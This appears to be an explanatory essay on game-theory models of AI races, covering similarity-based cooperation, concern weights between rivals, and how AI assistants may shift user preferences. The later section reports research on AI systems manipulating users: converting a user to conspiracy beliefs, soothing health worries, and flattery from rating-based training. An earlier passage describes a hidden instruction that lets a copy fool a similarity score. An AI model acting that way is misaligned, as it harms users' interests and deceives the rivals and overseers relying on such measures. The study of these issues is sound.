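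Developers are unlikely to show a rival all their code. Duclaux and colleagues therefore study programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. With no information, the programs play the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and in the experiments more information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium.

### Cooperating on a similarity score

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues model two developers who each submit a policy. They show that a single number, indicating roughly how different the two policies are, can be enough for cooperation if each policy receives it before acting.

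In the paper's example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each developer chooses a threshold for its policy. A measured difference is then calculated for each policy by adding a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each, to the gap between the two thresholds. The policy cooperates if its measured difference is no greater than its own threshold.

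If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. If one developer lowers its threshold to 0.9, its policy cooperates only 80 percent of the time. This makes the policies less alike, so the other policy cooperates only 90 percent of the time. The first developer gains 0.2 from its policy's defections but loses 0.3 from the other policy's, so its payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. Even a selfish developer that reasons causally therefore has no incentive to lower its threshold.

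Whether this works depends on the payoffs and the measure. If a lone defector got 5 instead of 4, as in the earlier dilemma, lowering the threshold to 0.9 would raise the developer's payoff to 3.08. The highest common threshold that could last would be 2/3. Each policy would then cooperate two-thirds of the time, and each developer would average about 2.56.

A better measure could restore full cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure, an equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it would get if the other player tried to minimise its payoff. In games like their example, and with some natural restrictions on the measure, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff.

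Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, however, and policies that started out random usually ended up defecting as they learned to respond to each other. Oesterheld and colleagues found partial cooperation when they trained policies to cooperate with copies and defect against random opponents before the policies learned to respond to each other.

Rival developers would also need a score they could trust. Kundu and colleagues found that some language models cooperated because of scores based on random coin tosses. Even a correctly calculated score can be misleading if it measures the wrong thing. Two copies might give the same answers to thousands of ordinary questions even though one has a private instruction to race whenever the other holds back. The score would have to measure how the copies decide whether to race, with the instructions they will actually use.

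## When independent preferences are a safe assumption

People who model races rarely know whether the rivals like each other, resent each other or tend to choose alike, and they usually leave these factors out. Leaving them out is safe if the payoffs already include every motive, if no player can affect another's outcome, or if the links between players are too weak to change anyone's choice. If players can affect each other, the modeller must also assume that they know each other's attitudes and that these attitudes last.

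### The payoffs already include every motive

If the numbers in a game are utilities, the prediction is the same whether they reflect greed, pity or spite. For example, a country in the RAND race might have a concern weight of 0.5, with a shared cost of 1.

| What happens | Own material payoff | Rival's material payoff | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| This country accelerates alone | 6.6 | 3.4 | 8.3 |
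| Both accelerate | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 3.4 | 6.6 | 6.7 |

A modeller who saw only the last column would correctly predict that this country wants to match its rival's choice, even without knowing that the country cares about its rival.

The prediction can fail when something changes the rival's payoff. Suppose an ally promises to pay the rival 2 if this country accelerates alone. Accelerating alone is then worth 6.6 + 0.5 × 5.4 = 9.3 to this country, more than the 9 from mutual restraint, because the payment offsets most of the rival's loss. A modeller who treated the utilities as independent would leave the figure at 8.3 and predict restraint. Predicting the effects of aid, sanctions or compensation therefore requires knowing the concern weight as well as the utilities.

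The payoffs in models of AI races are usually material, so they reflect a country's preferences only if the country doesn't care how its rival fares.

### No player can affect another's outcome

A small startup that rents computing power at a posted price may care whether its competitors do well or badly. But its own purchases don't noticeably change the price or what anyone else can buy, so it rents as much as it would if it didn't care.

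Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2011), in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, proved a version of this for whole economies. They assume that consumers take prices as given and always prefer more for themselves. They also assume that preferences are separable, meaning that a consumer's ranking of goods for its own use doesn't depend on what others consume or could afford. Such a consumer's utility has the form

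V(m(x), everything about the others)

where x is what the consumer buys, m(x) is how much it likes having x, and V rises with m. Since the consumer can't change anything about the others, it makes V as large as possible by making m as large as possible. The economy therefore has the same equilibria as one in which everyone cares only about their own consumption. Edgeworth's formula for sympathy and Fehr and Schmidt's for inequality aversion both fit this form.

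It follows that nobody can tell from purchases in such a market whether the buyers are kind or spiteful.

Separability fails if a company wants more chips than its rival, because its demand then rises whenever the rival buys more. The assumption that firms maximise profit can fail too. Dufwenberg and colleagues imagine a firm with one large shareholder and many small ones who together hold a majority. If the small shareholders envy the large one, they might vote to give up profits that matter far more to the large shareholder than to them.

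*Do social preferences matter in competitive markets?* (Heidhues and Riedel, 2007) identifies two more exceptions. Concern for others affects demand when there are public goods, such as safety research that every developer can use. It also typically affects behaviour under uncertainty. For example, someone whose neighbour owns shares in an AI company might buy the same shares to avoid falling behind if the price rises.

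The result is least reliable when there are few traders, because each can then move the price. *On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents* (Lombardi and Tonin, 2018) studies markets in which one side offers goods, the other offers payment, and each trader receives a share of the other side's offers in proportion to their contribution to their own side's. One example, which could equally describe trading chips for money, has two sellers and two buyers. If the sellers put a weight of −0.5 on each buyer's utility, nobody trades. Solving the same equations for other weights gives the following sales.

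| Sellers' weight on each buyer's utility | Quantity sold (selfish sellers = 100) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 196 |
| 0 | 100 |
| −0.1 | 36 |
| −0.25 or lower | 0 |

The effect is so large because a seller that offers more chips gives buyers more for the same money, and a spiteful seller counts the buyers' gain as its own loss.

Altruism can also end trade if the sellers care about each other. In another of Lombardi and Tonin's examples, the first seller puts a weight of 0.5 on the second's utility, and the second values money twice as highly as the first does. Given what the buyers spend, any money the first seller earns by offering more chips comes out of the second seller's share. The second seller's loss, at half weight, exactly cancels the first seller's gain, so the first seller gets nothing for giving up chips and leaves the market. The second seller would then get all the buyers' money however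 few chips it offered, so it keeps reducing its offer and no equilibrium with trade exists. If the altruism is towards the other side of the market instead, Lombardi and Tonin prove that an equilibrium with trade always exists, as long as somebody has enough to gain from trading.

A large number of traders doesn't by itself make independence a safe assumption. In the example with spiteful sellers, a weight of −0.1 on every buyer would reduce sales by 19 percent even with thousands of sellers and buyers, because each seller's slight effect on the price would reach thousands of buyers. The reduction disappears if sellers treat the price as fixed, as Dufwenberg and colleagues assume.

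Even where concern for others doesn't change what people do, it can change whether the result is good for them. Dufwenberg and colleagues give an example with three people and one good. The first and third people each own one unit, and the second owns none. The first values the third's consumption fully and the second's at two-thirds, and the third values the first's and second's consumption in the same way. Neither owner gives anything to the second person, because each would rather benefit the other owner. Yet if the second person received both units, each owner's utility would rise from 1 to 1.33, and the second person would also gain. A modeller can therefore safely assume independence when predicting prices in a competitive market, but not when judging whether a transfer would make everyone better off.

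### The links are too weak to change the outcome

A small concern weight makes no difference to a player that strongly prefers one option. In the RAND race, the type of game changes only when the weight crosses the threshold (g − c)/(g + c). If both countries' weights lie somewhere between −k and k, a modeller can ignore them when classifying the game unless c lies between

g(1 − k)/(1 + k) and g(1 + k)/(1 − k)

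With g = 1.6, this gives the following ranges.

| Largest plausible weight in either direction (k) | Shared costs at which the weight could matter |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.31 to 1.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 to 2.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 to 4.80 |

The example with a shared cost of 3 is therefore just outside the range for k = 0.3. But nobody can estimate the shared cost of a race for AGI to within a few tenths of a unit, and g is uncertain too. If a country that races alone wins 75 rather than 70 percent of the time, g rises from 1.6 to 2 and each limit in the table rises by a quarter.

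Whether a weight is small enough to ignore also depends on the size of the harm. Suppose publishing a model would earn a developer $1 million but cost a rival $500 million by exposing the rival's customers to fraud. A concern weight of just over 0.2 percent would be enough to stop the developer from publishing.

A small weight on a rival's payoff can matter in a coordination game even when it is far from the threshold at which the equilibria change. With a shared cost of 3, a selfish country must be 53 percent confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. The required confidence is 44 percent with a weight of 0.1 and 65 percent with a weight of −0.1. A country that is 60 percent confident would therefore hold back in the first two cases and race in the third, although the equilibria are the same in all three.

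### Each player knows the other's attitude

A state with independent preferences may still race because it thinks its rival is hostile. Suppose a selfish state in the RAND race with a shared cost of 3 thinks there is a probability h that its rival is spiteful enough to race whatever happens, and that otherwise the rival will hold back. By racing, the state gains 1.6 against a hostile rival and loses 1.4 against any other. It should race if

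1.6h > 1.4(1 − h)

which means if h is above about 47 percent. The general formula is (c − g)/c, which gives 20 percent for a shared cost of 2 and 84 percent for a shared cost of 10.

Two selfish states will therefore both race if each thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other is hostile. Each then gets a payoff of 3 instead of the 6 it would have got if both had shown restraint, even though neither is hostile.

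Even a modest suspicion can lead a state to race if each state worries about what the other suspects. Suppose a state thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is hostile, and a 30 percent chance that a non-hostile rival will race out of fear. If a hostile rival always races, the total chance that the rival races is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51 percent, so the state should race.

Seeing its rival race would then seem to confirm the state's suspicion, raising the probability that the rival is hostile from 30 to 59 percent (0.3/0.51). That is enough to justify racing in a later contest with the same payoffs, even if the state no longer expects a merely frightened rival to race.

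A spiteful rival will race whatever happens, but so will one that believes the shared cost is only 1, or one that expects to be conquered if it comes second, as in Powell's argument about war. A cautious state therefore has to add up the chances of all these cases. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both countries have the same information and see the risks the same way.

Uncertainty about a rival's attitudes does no harm in two cases. With a shared cost of 1, a selfish state races whatever it believes about its rival. And if a state could observe its rival's choice before making its own, it could match that choice without guessing the motive. The second case is a strong argument for inspections, since a government can probably learn more about a rival's data centres than about its attitudes.

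### Attitudes stay the same

States that are indifferent to each other may come to hate each other during a race. In Segal and Sobel's model of reciprocity, for example, an opponent's bad behaviour can make a player's concern weight negative.

Suppose two selfish countries with a shared cost of 3 are both holding back, and one wrongly concludes that the other has cheated. If its preferences stay the same, it will hold back again once it is 53 percent confident that the other will too. If resentment lowers its concern weight to −0.25, it needs to be 89 percent confident. If the weight falls to −0.4, it will keep racing even after inspectors prove that nobody cheated. A modeller who assumed fixed preferences would greatly underestimate the damage from a false alarm.

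Resentment also depends on how the other side explains itself. Sobel expects the fired executive would be less inclined to retaliate if he thought his boss had no choice, or if the company had warned him and rewarded his service. If so, an employer should worry more about how it treats people before it fires them than about penalties for sabotage afterwards. Similarly, a government that has to speed up a military AI project for reasons unrelated to its rival might prevent some hostility by explaining those reasons in advance.

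People's own choices can also change their preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. People also tend to persist with failing projects they have already invested in. A government with no strong view about racing might therefore become attached to it after spending heavily on data centres, although most of this evidence is about individuals.

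Over longer periods, institutions can shape what people want. *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) treats this as a cultural consequence of markets and other economic institutions. Schools and public health campaigns try to change preferences deliberately. Kanwal and Tran also describe an experiment in which researchers added simple software agents to a network of people. The agents encouraged certain pairs to cooperate, and cooperation rose across the network. But the people may have changed only their expectations of each other, not how much they cared about each other.

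If institutions can change concern weights, a model with fixed weights may undervalue joint projects between rivals. In the RAND race with a shared cost of 1, a joint laboratory that raised both countries' weights from 0 to 0.25 would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, even if the laboratory produced no useful research.

### When an AI system changes what its user wants

An AI system that serves a user can also influence the preferences it serves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore this and order fast food. It isn't clear which request the assistant should respect.

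The problem is worse if the assistant caused the change. If developers trained it to maximise Alice's eventual satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. Alice would then be truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

Carroll and colleagues represent this with a separate reward function for each state of mind the user could be in. The system's actions affect both the world and the user's next state of mind. Telling the system to satisfy the user's preferences is ambiguous whenever no way of behaving is best under all of these functions. In another of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. He would rate the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as they come in will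 convert him if it expects at least three rounds. Before the conversion, Bob wants the system never to show him such material, but afterwards he wants it always to do so.

The same ambiguity can affect how much a user cares about somebody else. The user in the earlier example valued a rush delivery at −$20 because it harmed a supplier. If the assistant first persuaded the user that the supplier's losses didn't matter, the user would value the delivery at the full $100 it saved. Training an assistant on users' later satisfaction would reward this persuasion, even if nobody intended to make users more selfish.

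Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which preferences should count, and find a problem with each.

| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the user has at each moment | The system gains by making the user easier to please |
| Those the user has at the end | Earlier objections to being influenced count for nothing |
| Those the user has at the start | The system may stop the user from changing for good reasons |
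| Those the user would have had without the system | The system can't help the user develop better preferences |
| Those at each moment, with a ban on influence | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
| Those at the present moment, ignoring the future | The system is less capable and may still influence the user |
| One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
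| All the sets the user could come to have, none of which may be worse off than if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option that qualifies |

Existing systems seem to have some of these problems. Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly follow the first rule in the table. The usual method of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles the second, because people rate an answer after reading it. This may help explain why chatbots flatter users. Making a system plan less far ahead prevents some kinds of manipulation but encourages others, such as clickbait, which wins attention immediately and loses the user's trust only later.

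Later work has proposed broader aims without resolving the ambiguity. Kanwal and Tran want developers to govern how AI systems influence preferences over time, so that people would endorse the changes on reflection and have some protection from manipulation. Somebody would still have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns of the opposite danger, that a system tied closely to a user's past preferences will fit less and less well as society changes. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

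In models of delegation, a user's concern weight may therefore depend on which AI system the user has. A modeller who measured people's attitudes before they had assistants, and assumed that the assistants would act on those attitudes, could be wrong even if every assistant was faithful to its user at every moment.

### The case for leaving the links out

The best argument for independence is that a modeller can invent a concern weight to explain almost anything. If a country races at a shared cost of 3 while its rival holds back, the modeller can say the country's weight is below −0.30. If the country matches its rival's restraint at a shared cost of 1, the modeller can say the weight is above 0.23. If the country does both, the modeller can say the weight changed in between.

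Links between players' preferences also make models more complicated. With two players, fixed concern weights add two parameters to a model. If each player has a different weight for every other player, the weights add 20 parameters with five players and 90 with ten. Weights that also depend on what the other players do add even more parameters and can give a game more equilibria. A simple model with a few wrong assumptions may be more useful than a realistic one that is consistent with any outcome.

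Sobel accepts part of this criticism. He writes, "Rejecting a model is easy, rejecting an approach is nearly impossible." A specific formula with a fixed weight can fail, as it would for the country that both raced at a cost of 3 and held back at a cost of 1. Such behaviour can't refute the general idea that players care about each other, but it can't refute the general idea that they are selfish either. Selfish and patient players can sustain practically any outcome in repeated games, so a modeller can usually find a repeated game that explains what happened.

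A modeller who assumes independent preferences can still adjust the material payoffs. In the RAND example, a selfish country would race alone at a shared cost of 3 if coming second were worth less than −5 to it. After the fact, a modeller can claim that a government secretly feared conquest as easily as that it secretly hated its rival.

The criticism is therefore a good reason to start with a weight of zero, but not to stop there. Modellers could also report how large the weight would have to be to change their conclusion. Abraham and colleagues could have done this with one extra line of algebra. Few readers will worry if the answer is 0.8, but if it is 0.03, the prediction depends on whether the true weight is below 0.03, which nobody has measured.

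### Evidence that could settle the choice

The most useful test would be to estimate a weight in one setting and use it unchanged to predict behaviour in another. Sobel calls for experiments on whether preferences are stable across games, roles and people. A researcher might estimate a government's weight as −0.1 from trade disputes, then apply it to negotiations over AI. If the shared cost is 3, a government with that weight should hold back when it is 80 percent confident that its rival will hold back too. If it raced anyway, either the estimate would be wrong or the weight would not carry over from trade to AI.

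The researcher would need to study disputes in which one side could affect the other, because ordinary purchases in competitive markets don't show whether buyers care about others. They would also face the same identification problem as with language models, since a government's choices reflect its beliefs and mistakes as well as its preferences.

The timing of retaliation can help distinguish resentment from calculation. Sobel points out that if the fired executive were punishing his old company to improve his future prospects, he would be less likely to do so the older he was, because he would have fewer working years left to benefit. Similarly, a leader about to leave office gains little from a reputation for toughness. If such leaders retaliate as often as newly elected ones, resentment becomes a more plausible explanation, although they may also care about their party's or country's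 reputation.

Researchers could test whether AI systems change how much people care about each other by randomly giving some people an AI assistant and others none. Both groups would repeatedly divide money between themselves and a competitor over several months. The comparison group is necessary because people's preferences also change without AI. Both groups should get identical questions, since wording alone can change the answers. Kanwal and Tran note that people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent.
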